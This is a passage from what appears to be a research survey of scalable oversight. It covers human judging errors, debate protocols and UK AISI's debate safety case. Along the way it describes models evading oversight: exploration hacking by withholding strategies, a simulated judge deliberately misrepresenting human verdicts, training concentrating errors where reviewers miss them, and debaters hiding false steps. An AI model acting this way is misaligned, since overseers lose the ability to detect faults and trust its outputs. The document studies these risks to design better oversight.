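Asking five people about each leaf means paying for five times as many answers as asking one. Developers can get the same majority answer for less by asking people one at a time and stopping when three agree, which takes 3.2 answers per leaf on average.

The combination rule determines how a mistake affects the root. Under "all must hold", one wrong "no" rejects a sound finding. An unsound finding with one false leaf passes only if people get that leaf wrong and the other fifteen right, which happens about 2% of the time. Random mistakes under this rule therefore mostly cause sound findings to be rejected.

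This suggests a cheaper plan of asking one person about each leaf and consulting two others only after a "no". If the majority of the three then decides, the chance of rejecting the sound tutoring finding falls from 56% to about 8%, and the plan needs fewer than 18 answers in total on average. However, an unsound finding with one false leaf passes about 5% of the time instead of 2%.

### When people share a mistake

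Voting can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose that on 1% of leaves everyone has the same false belief, and that on the rest each person makes independent mistakes 4% of the time. One person still gets about 5% of leaves wrong. But if five people vote on each leaf, the chance of at least one wrong answer in twenty leaves is 19%, compared with 2% if all mistakes were independent. Adding more voters can't reduce it below 18%.

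When most people are wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If 60% of qualified people would answer a leaf wrongly, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

Training can also steer a model towards these leaves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimisation concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the error rate is 5% on ordinary questions, it may therefore be higher on questions that a trained model writes.

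Past measurements of human accuracy may be too high for another reason. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people evaluate a model's output. The evaluators knew things that the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

The most developed remedy comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its paper *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. In a debate over Alice's claim, Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions as untrustworthy, and he can replace the human answers to those questions with whatever he likes. When both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would survive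 any set of human errors of that size.

This test is hard for the tutoring tree to pass, because Bob can make the root false by changing the answer at one leaf, and one leaf is a tiny fraction of all the questions people might answer. To pass, Alice would need several independent reasons for each condition, as she would under the robustness requirement of Chen and colleagues.

It is also hard to decide which questions the error rate ε refers to. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may produce strange questions that nearly all fall in the other 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters produce but may not know what the normal questions are, and the error rate on either set of questions is still an assumption.

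Bob's rule is also far too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. UK AISI borrows an idea from cross-examination and has a copy of Bob, saved before the debate, decide whether to mark each question. Developers reset the copy after every answer so it can't adapt, and test it on randomly chosen questions to make sure it doesn't mark too many. The drawback is that Bob has to work out a great deal in advance.

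In the comments, a reader asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare with. One reply was that larger teams with more time can sometimes give better answers, which would reveal some of the errors. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful, then lower it slightly. This sets ε near the highest error rate at which the system still works, but people's actual error rate could still be higher.

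Other proposals are meant to improve the answers themselves. *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum post, suggests modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell true claims from false ones from how readily they say "yes". For example, a judge who says "yes" to 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones is about as good at telling them apart as one who says "yes" to 80% and 15%, but says "yes" more readily. Developers could correct for this difference if they had enough test questions with known answers. The correction might have helped with Ought's judges, who tended to believe what they read.

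Developers can also give people a model as an assistant, which UK AISI lists among its open problems. However, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a fact-checking experiment in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

### A few good labels or many cheap ones

With a fixed budget, developers can buy a few careful answers or many rough ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using seven sets of yes-or-no tasks on subjects such as reading comprehension, science and grammar.

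The good labels were the correct answers from the datasets, at an invented price of $1 each. The cheap labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, at $0.10 each. Mallen and Belrose trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on cheap labels and then on good ones, and varied how they split the budget between them. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three of the tasks.

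| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

Buying only cheap labels worked best with very little money, and only good ones with plenty. In between, a mixture was best. With $257, 90% of the labels were cheap, but they accounted for about half the money. With $1,025, cheap labels accounted for about 4% of the money.

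Two variations improved on this. Putting two worked examples in each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65. Buying good labels for the examples where the model's confidence was lowest raised it from 77% to 79% at $257, though accuracy varied nearly as much between random runs. The second variation resembles the flagging step.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after training on ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. The labels probably taught it little about the subjects and mainly brought out what it already knew. They can't supply a key unknown in the same way. For example, a model that doesn't know whether tutors at one school rehearsed the test questions can't learn that from ten answers about other schools.

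The experiment also used a small model instead of human labellers, and its mistakes may differ from those of hurried people. The budgets exclude the 8,000 correct labels used to train it. Mallen and Belrose expect real labels for hard problems to cost orders of magnitude more than $1.

*Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a training method that uses the model's confidence to decide which labels to buy. The paper proves, under simplified, linear assumptions about the task, that the method's total shortfall against the best possible choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels in the budget.

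*REALM* (2026) trains a model on labels from people of uneven reliability, giving unreliable annotators less weight early on so that the model never memorises their mistakes. Its advantage over ordinary training on the same labels persisted when training ran five to ten times as long. The method could make cheap human labels more useful, but it is unlikely to help when everyone makes the same mistake, because no annotator then looks less reliable than the others.

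### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need more knowledge than any one expert has. Suppose the question is what best explains the pupils' gain in reading, and the options are the tutoring, practice on the test questions, weak readers dropping out, and extra attention from adults. An expert on tests may be able to rule out practice without knowing which of the other three is right.

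*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such answers. For each question, a program picks one option at random and asks the specialist for that option whether it is correct. The specialist's reply either confirms that option as the answer or rules it out.

Developers can then estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the right answers. With four options, a model that is 70% accurate picks a wrong option 30% of the time. The option that the specialist ruled out is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones, so the model picks it 10% of the time and avoids it 90% of the time. In general, if there are K options and the model avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of questions, its estimated accuracy is:

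(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

For K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, which is correct.

Choosing the option at random is essential. If specialists choose which option to reject, they may pick the silliest one. A model that never chooses silly options then gets an estimated accuracy of 100%, no matter how often it chooses wrongly among the others.

Ruling out an option also gives less information than a full answer. To match the precision of one full answer, developers need 1 + (K − 2)/A of these partial answers, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. They need about four with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with sixteen options and 20% accuracy. Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate more when there are more options, because an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by K − 1 points.

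Yin and colleagues tested this without specialists, by generating the partial answers from known correct ones. In five tests on standard question sets, they combined an estimate of the model's accuracy from a small sample of full answers with one from a larger number of partial answers, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. The combined estimate differed from the model's accuracy on the whole set by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for the full answers alone. It was closer in three tests and further away in two.

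Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, search for better ways of organising a model's work, such as drafting several answers and then choosing one. They change the prompts and steps around the model without changing the model itself. Yin and colleagues also used partial answers as the training signal for this search, in place of the usual accuracy score. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on graduate-level science questions, mathematics and the classification of medical abstracts.

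The size of these gains is uncertain. Yin and colleagues tried both q and the estimated accuracy as the score, and reported whichever worked better. On the science questions, ADAS reached 47.2% with q but 42.4% with the estimated accuracy. Both scores rank systems in the same order on the same questions, so the gap must come from chance or from how the search responds to the size of the scores.

In an argument tree, this method suits a node where the question is which of several explanations is right. The model has to write a fixed list of options, and the list must include the right one.

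### Treating the person as a checker who makes mistakes

The protocols that count human answers mostly define the right answer as whatever people would say. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead assumes that a claim is true or false and that the person checking it may make mistakes. The analysis uses three numbers for each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly;
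- c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly;
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model supplies what the check needs.

If every human mistake lets a false claim through, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this bound after each passed check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only when the score reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below δ. For δ = 5%, the score must reach 20.

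This gives two bounds. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model outputs. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of a × c over all the checks, provided the person has time for enough of them. Each extra check makes both false and true claims less likely to pass.

For the tutoring tree, suppose a person checks randomly chosen leaves and gets 95% of the checks right, and the model always supplies the right material. The finding must pass 49 checks in a row to be accepted, and a sound finding is guaranteed only an 8% chance of doing so. Checking each of the sixteen leaves once is better, with at most a 5% chance of accepting an unsound finding and at least a 44% chance of accepting a sound one. If a majority of three independent people decides each leaf, these bounds improve to 0.7% and 89%.

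Longer lists are harder still. In the paper's example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, one of which is that no speaker has to be in two places at once. If the organiser draws requirements at random and does 90% of the checks correctly, accepting the schedule with δ = 5% takes more than 300 passes. The guarantee for a correct schedule is then practically zero. To guarantee 90%, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks.

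Shorter reviews can satisfy both bounds when each check is strong. In another example, a correct check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and drops 0.1 percentage points with each check because of fatigue. Any review of two to eleven checks then accepts at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones.

The same analysis shows that splitting a claim helps the person checking it only if the parts are easy enough to make up for having more of them and less effort to spend on each. One example compares multiplying two matrices in full with running five quick random tests of the product, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time. Under the assumed difficulty of each task, a person doing the full multiplication could accept a false result 6.2% of the time, just above the 5% limit. With the five tests, this falls to 3.3%,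 and the person still accepts at least 91% of correct results. But if the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both the limit on false results and the target for correct ones.

The paper doesn't measure c for real people. Doing so would be difficult because the bound has to hold for every check, including when a model presents accurate material in a confusing way. An average success rate across many people and questions wouldn't establish that.

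### Replacing people with a model

The cheapest way to estimate human answers is to have a model predict them. At $70 a leaf, the average in the first column of the budget, having people answer 10,000 leaves would cost $700,000. If the model does this and people check a random 299 of its predictions, the human work costs about $21,000. As in the audits of unflagged leaves, if the model agreed with people on all 299, its rate of disagreement with them would be below 1%, with 95% confidence.

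This measures agreement with people, not truth. The version of Buhl's safety case that UK AISI posted online requires separate limits on how often people are systematically wrong and how often the simulated judge systematically differs from them. The errors can add up. If people are wrong on 5% of leaves and the model differs from them on 1%, the model could be wrong on 6%.

For the first limit, the suggested evidence comes from testing people in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. The results may not carry over to subjects without known answers, where developers can look for familiar biases but may miss others. For the second limit, the main worry is that the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps to help the model in training. UK AISI suggests testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but does not say whether a capable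 judge could pass.

Model judges can also fail on harder questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right. Haiku was judging the answers itself rather than predicting what people would say, but a model that predicts human answers could have similar trouble with unfamiliar questions.

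Training can make unfamiliar questions more common. Suppose the stand-in disagrees with people on 20% of leaves about how schools run their tests, but on only 0.6% of other leaves. If 2% of leaves are about school tests, the overall disagreement is 1%. If the model in training learns that the stand-in readily accepts such leaves, and they grow to 30% of all leaves, disagreement rises to more than 6%, although the stand-in hasn't changed.

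Developers therefore have to restart these spot-checks, like the audits, after each round of training. The safety case relies on continued training during use to prevent the model's error rate from rising, but that training uses the same kind of reward as before. If the simulated judge is wrong about a new type of question, more training against it will reinforce the mistake, so developers also need to retrain the judge on fresh human answers to those questions.

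## Training the model on the labelled tree

A human answer helps to settle one question, and can then serve as training data so that the model needs less help with later questions.

Suppose the model has written the tutoring tree and people have answered the four leaves where its confidence was low. They say that the markers did not know which pupils had tutoring, nearly all pupils sat the test, and the gain is large enough to matter. But they also say that the tutors rehearsed the test questions, so the finding is unsound under "all must hold". People could have stopped at that leaf, but the developers paid for all four answers because they wanted the labels.

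### Three ways to use the same labels

| Use | What the model sees in training | Target | What the tutoring tree supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the direct answer | The paper and the question, without the tree | The answer at the root | "Not sound" |
| Reward debaters | A debate that ends at one leaf | A win or a loss, according to the human verdict on that leaf | A win for Bob if he picks the leaf about rehearsal |
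| Train a predictor | One leaf and its context | The human answer to that leaf | Four leaves with their answers |

The last step of amplification is to train the model to give the tree's answer directly. Suppose the model, when asked without a tree, gives the finding a 60% chance of being sound. The target is 0%, so its squared error is 0.36, and training lowers its estimate for papers with similar faults. If all four human answers had been "yes", the target would have been 89% rather than 100%, because the other twelve leaves depend on the model's own estimates. Once the model can answer in one step, the whole question can become a single leaf in a larger tree, such as one on whether a city should pay for tutoring.

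The claims in the middle of the tree can also serve as training targets, but some of their labels don't depend on any human answer. The claim that the test measured reading is labelled false because of a human answer. The claim that the groups were comparable gets its 96% entirely from the model, which gave each of the four leaves under it 99%. Training on that figure would train the model to match its own estimates.

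Random human mistakes also distort these targets. Under the "all must hold" rule, they mostly cause sound findings to be rejected. If one person answers each of the four leaves and is wrong 5% of the time, a sound finding gets the target "not sound" 19% of the time. Collecting more trees doesn't correct this.

During training, Alice claims that the finding is sound, and Bob picks a leaf. If he picks the one about rehearsal, the human verdict goes against Alice, so Bob wins and gets the higher reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, so Bob becomes more likely to pick that leaf and Alice less likely to make that claim. If the debate ends on one of the four leaves that people have already judged, the developers don't need a new human answer.

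The reward for a single debate can be misleading. If Alice falsely calls the finding sound and Bob picks the leaf about attendance, she wins. When Bob picks among the sixteen leaves at random, she wins 94% of the time with this claim. She always wins if she instead calls the finding unsound and names the leaf about rehearsal. Training has to detect that difference of six percentage points from many debates, which gets easier as Bob improves.

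A predictor learns from the leaves one at a time. The model had given the four leaves a 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance of being true. The leaf about rehearsal, at 60%, turned out false, so its squared error is 0.36. The other three were true, with squared errors of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Training reduces such errors across many trees, so the predictor can learn how often tutors rehearse test questions when a paper doesn't mention it, or how large a gain people consider worthwhile.

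In later trees, the predictor can answer routine leaves and help decide which ones to flag. But it has learned only from leaves that the model doubted, which are not typical, so developers should add the answers from random audits to its training data. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people and models can also respond differently to the same debate. A predictor of people's verdicts after a debate therefore has to be trained on verdicts from people who have read one.

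### Which answers cost human time

In doubly-efficient debate, a person answers only the verifier's question. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters predict all the other answers from what they learned before the debates began or from verdicts in earlier debates. Training therefore uses one human answer for each question the verifier asks, however many answers the debaters predict.

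The game gives the debaters a reason to predict accurately, so the developers don't have to check each prediction. If Alice wrongly predicts that people will accept a leaf, Bob can win by sending that leaf to the verifier. If Bob wrongly predicts that people will reject it, he wastes his only challenge.

The cost of human labels can still be high, because training needs many debates. Suppose a run has 100 rounds, with 32 questions per round and three debates on each question. It would need 9,600 verdicts on leaves, which would cost $672,000 at $70 a leaf, the average in the budget for the tutoring tree.

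The predictions also improve unevenly, because debaters learn most about the kinds of leaves they often dispute. If they never dispute leaves about how schools run their tests, for example, no person judges those leaves, and the debaters' beliefs about them don't change.

After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate on each new question, but without people. The user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. In the five-step cycle, key unknowns still have to go to people after training, because the debaters can't predict them reliably.

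### Honesty against any opponent or against a particular one

Debate training changes both players at once, so it matters whether honesty remains the best strategy as the opponent changes.

Li and colleagues show that following their protocol honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy for both Alice and Bob, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob puts a probability on every sub-claim and Alice chooses where to continue, has a weaker guarantee based on a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy knowing that Bob, the follower, will see it and make his best reply. For every dishonest strategy Alice might choose, Bob has a strategy that beats it, but he may need a different one for each.

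To see why this makes training harder, suppose that in a small game Alice can hide a false leaf under either of two conditions, and Bob can check one condition per debate.

| Bob's strategy | Alice's error is under the first condition | Alice's error is under the second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the first | Caught | Missed |
| Always check the second | Missed | Caught |
| Choose at random | Caught half the time | Caught half the time |

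If Alice hides her errors under the first condition, training teaches Bob to check that condition. Alice then learns to hide them under the second, Bob learns to check there instead, and this cycle can continue without Alice ever becoming honest. Bob can avoid the cycle by choosing at random which condition to check. Over five debates on the same claim, he then has a 97% chance of catching an error at least once, whichever condition it is under, so he has little to gain from learning Alice's habits.

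Li and colleagues write that dominant strategies are in practice much more stable and tractable to train towards, but they don't test this. A dominant strategy can still be hard to learn if its advantage is small, as when a dishonest Alice loses only one run in 64.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob has to be the follower because the proof constructs him in response to a fixed Alice. The construction corrects errors in Bob's probabilities that Alice could exploit, one at a time, until no large ones remain. If Alice changes, this process has to start again. The paper therefore recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her.

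The theorem also requires training to come very close to the equilibrium. Suppose the splits have a sensitivity of 4, the debate has three levels, and developers want Alice to be right more than 95% of the time. Then the theorem applies only if neither player could gain more than about 0.00004 points on average by changing strategy, in a game where one debate can be worth a whole point. If rewards typically vary by 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring an average that precisely takes about six million debates. A less exact equilibrium might produce honest answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

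### A small test of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on this game using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The root claim was that a given option is the right answer. In each round, the prover (Alice) split the current claim into sub-claims, the estimator (Bob) gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to continue with. At the end, an oracle judged the leaf.

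Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, and were then trained separately. The oracle was a pair of larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and no people took part. The two models judged each leaf several times and took a majority vote.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each question. The estimator was updated after every iteration to reduce its Brier score against the oracle's verdicts. The prover was updated after every fifth iteration using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that tries several outputs for the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The prover earned reward for finding sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged and for writing splits that led to correct answers.

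For comparison, Guan and Hou ran debates on 300 questions without training either player. The estimator's Brier scores varied widely. A few appeared to be a perfect zero only because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

Training changed little. The estimator's Brier scores stayed below the worst peaks but didn't steadily improve, and its accuracy stayed around 60%, which is only slightly better than guessing if true and false sub-claims are equally common. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence, which measures how far a trained model's outputs have moved from the original's, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou conclude that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same.

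They repeated the test with models of three and eight billion parameters. The Brier scores still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

The three-billion-parameter model's debates were uninformative. In one transcript, the first sub-claim didn't represent the claim above it, and the leaf had little to do with the first sub-claim. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. An estimator that always gives 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so its probabilities don't indicate where the argument is weak.

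Guan and Hou describe the problem as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They call the failures structural rather than a result of scale, but their listed limitations include small models, shallow trees and a training signal that never directly rewarded good splits.

The results are better evidence that the players didn't learn than that the game taught them to be dishonest. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so it had only about 20 updates in 100 iterations. Its negative rewards may even have been correct, since in theory a prover that writes invalid splits should lose. But training could reinforce coherent splits only if the prover sometimes wrote them.

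A control would have helped separate the possible causes. Guan and Hou describe a baseline in which the same model learns from known correct answers with the same computing budget, but they don't report its results. If that model had improved while the debaters didn't, the game would have been a likely cause, whereas if neither had improved, the model or the budget would have been more likely. They also didn't report accuracy on held-out questions or test obfuscated arguments, which prover-estimator debate was designed to handle.

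Their proposed next steps address some of these problems. They would first make sure the oracle gives stable verdicts, then collect coherent splits and train the estimator on those alone. They would train both players together only after that, and leave obfuscated arguments until last.

Debate training has worked with a larger model and a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. This result makes it unwise to generalise from a model with one billion parameters, but it doesn't show that prover-estimator debate would work at the larger scale, because each debate had only one criticism and no tree.

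### Training a critic, and a critic of the critic

Some of the strongest results for this kind of training come from work on mathematical proofs. Li and colleagues call the method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems that required them, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. Shao and colleagues then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it. The verifier's reward was one minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

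A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets this reward in full even if it invents the faults it lists. To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's criticisms, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those scores to judge whether the faults were real and justified the verifier's score. The verifier's original reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score with invented faults earned little. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

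The model that writes the proofs then trained against the verifier. It had to write a proof and an assessment of its own proof, and its reward, if it followed the required format, was:

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its own criticism)

When its proof has a fatal flaw, the model receives a reward of 0 if it rates the proof as perfect, and 0.24 if it scores the proof 0 and correctly explains the flaw. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The model therefore gets the highest reward by solving the problem, but it still gets some reward for identifying where it failed. Developers could use the same idea in the flagging step to reward a model for marking its own doubtful premises.

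People did less of the scoring as training went on. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent criticisms, and several meta-verifications checked every criticism that reported a fault. If these checks upheld enough of the criticisms with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If they upheld no faults, the proof got 1. Otherwise the researchers could discard the proof or send it to a mathematician. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

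This is close to training a model to predict human answers and then using it in place of people. It has the same weakness as running any one model repeatedly, because if the verifier misses a fault every time, the faulty proof gets a perfect label.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked these proofs. The scores depended on a large search as well as training. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 criticisms of each proof, then rewrote the best proofs in up to 16 rounds.

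The comparison with Guan and Hou's test is uneven. Shao and colleagues started from a far more capable model that could already write and improve proofs. Their critics also earned reward for agreeing with experts, while a debater earns it for winning. Finally, a mathematician can usually find a fault in a proof by reading it carefully, but careful reading can't show whether tutors rehearsed a test.

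### Training from the answer at the root

The methods so far start from human judgements of leaves or whole proofs. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use labels only on the root claim and learn the strength of each argument below it through training.

In this system, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim, forming a tree with only one level. A second model gives each argument a score between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines the scores into a strength for the claim. A strength of at least two thirds means "true", one third or less means "false", and anything between means "uncertain".

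The formula is smooth enough that training can calculate how a small change in each argument's score would change the claim's strength. If the strength is too high, training lowers the scores of supporting arguments and raises those of opposing ones, making the largest changes to the scores that affect the claim most.

In the tutoring tree, the estimated chance that the root holds under "all must hold" is the product of the leaf estimates, or about 27% before people answer anything. If developers know only that the finding is unsound, training lowers all sixteen leaf estimates, including the fifteen that are right. The leaf about rehearsal gets the largest correction because it had the lowest estimate, but its share is less than a tenth of the total. Training on many trees might eventually teach the model that claims about rehearsal often fail, but a human answer to the leaf gives the same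 information at once.

Freedman and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 1,000 claims. They tested it on 750 claims from existing datasets, evenly divided among the three labels, and on 1,746 real-world claims. The table gives accuracy. For the real-world claims, this is the average of the accuracies for the three labels, because most of those claims are false.

| System | 750 balanced claims | Real-world claims |
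|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, no training | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained writer | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Arguments, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments, trained writer and scorer | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training the scorer helped much more than training the writer, and training both was no better than training the scorer alone. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the scorer, which they trained first, may have been poorly suited to the trained writer's arguments. A similar mismatch could arise in the five-step cycle if developers train the model that writes trees but keep an old predictor of human answers.

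The gain also depended on which model wrote the training arguments. The scorer in the table learned from arguments written by GPT-5. With arguments written by Qwen3-8B, the same method reached only 58.8% on the balanced claims, about the same as without training.

A scorer could give better answers at the root while judging the arguments less well. Freedman and colleagues tested whether the scores ranked arguments in the expected order of quality. The untrained scorer had a rank correlation of 0.88 with that order, while the scorer that reached 67.7% accuracy on the balanced claims had a correlation of only 0.71. Adding penalties for ranking arguments wrongly and for scoring paraphrases differently raised the correlation to 0.92 but reduced accuracy on the balanced claims to 58.4%.

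If developers train the model only on the root, it can learn leaf scores that happen to produce the right answer but identify weak leaves less reliably. This matters for any method that later uses the leaf scores, such as flagging, so human answers to individual leaves remain useful even when the answer at the root is known.

### What a safety argument needs from training

The debate safety case that UK AISI posted online sets out what developers would have to show before they could rely on an agent trained by debate. For the training itself, the main requirement is an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither player could do much better with any other strategy, including one that training never tried. This has three parts:

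- Players that reach such an equilibrium exist and need only a realistic amount of computing power.
- Training has settled down, so that more of it brings little improvement.
- The point at which it settled is close to the global equilibrium and not just better than nearby strategies.

UK AISI expects theory to supply the first. For the second, it suggests checking that the returns from training are diminishing and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Guan and Hou's results show why both checks are necessary. Their prover's reward had stopped improving, which alone could be mistaken for convergence, but the prover's splits made no sense.

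The third part is the hardest, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries. Suppose Bob's best attack is to question how schools run their tests, but he tries it in only one debate in 100,000 on average. In 10,000 debates, there is a 90% chance that he never tries it. Alice's weak claims about school tests then keep winning, and the rewards look stable.

A capable model might also deliberately avoid a strategy, which UK AISI calls exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument because he doesn't want people to know about it. The safety case therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. UK AISI says nobody currently knows how to get one.

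It lists several early ideas. Developers could hold Alice fixed, keep training Bob against her and see whether her reward falls. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the earlier training didn't miss much. They could also take many samples from a model they trust and use the best one to estimate how much reward was available. UK AISI expects a solution to need new methods for examining the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

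Exploration helps only if the reward is right. UK AISI expects random mistakes by judges to average out over many debates, so its concern is systematic error. Random mistakes can average out in debate rewards because each reward depends on one leaf, but this doesn't apply in the same way to a model that learns the direct answer, since a random mistake at any leaf can reverse the answer it is trained to give.

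The last condition is continued training while the agent is in use, which corrects mistakes only after they happen. UK AISI therefore limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage. Even there, it doesn't think current techniques can support a strong argument.

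## Arguments whose error nobody can find

Debate depends on Bob finding a false leaf for a person to judge. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither can tell which.

### Splitting an easy question into hard ones

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that the security company RSA published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and no known method could find them in a practical amount of time. A computer can still quickly show that the number isn't prime, because the standard tests for this don't look for factors.

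Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether this number has any prime factors, not counting the number itself. Suppose Alice falsely says that it has none. She picks a number X and splits her claim in two:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Bob has run a primality test, so he knows these claims can't both be true. But the rules require him to attack one of them, and he doesn't know which is false. If he could always tell, he could repeat the question on smaller and smaller ranges and find a factor after about a thousand answers. Reliably naming the false claim is therefore as hard as factoring the number. Alice has chosen X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side, so Bob can only guess.

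Alice can also split the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no prime factor of the number. At most two of these claims are false, because the number has only two prime factors. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, Bob may then have to check every range, in which case the splitting saves him no work. Alice doesn't need to know where the factors are, because she makes the same claim about every range.

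Alice has replaced a question both debaters can answer with many that neither can answer. Checking the split doesn't expose this problem because the combination rule is correct. If all the ranges were empty, the number would be prime.

### What the judge sees

Two hypothetical debates each concern an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. In the first, the conclusion is true and every step is right, but Bob dishonestly claims that there is a mistake somewhere that he can't find. In the second, the conclusion is false because one step is wrong, and Bob makes the same claim honestly. The judge reads much the same exchange in both debates and can learn more only by checking steps.

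| Steps checked at random | Chance that all pass if one step is false | Judge's confidence in the argument if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% |
| 500 | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

The last column is for a judge who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. Even 100 successful checks barely change the judge's mind. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check nearly every step doesn't need a complicated debate. Both sides could instead write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

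They don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice. The honest side could explain that checking a proof of the primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in that proof is good evidence that there isn't one. Failing to find a mistake in Alice's ranges is little evidence that she is right, because nobody would expect to find it even if it were there.

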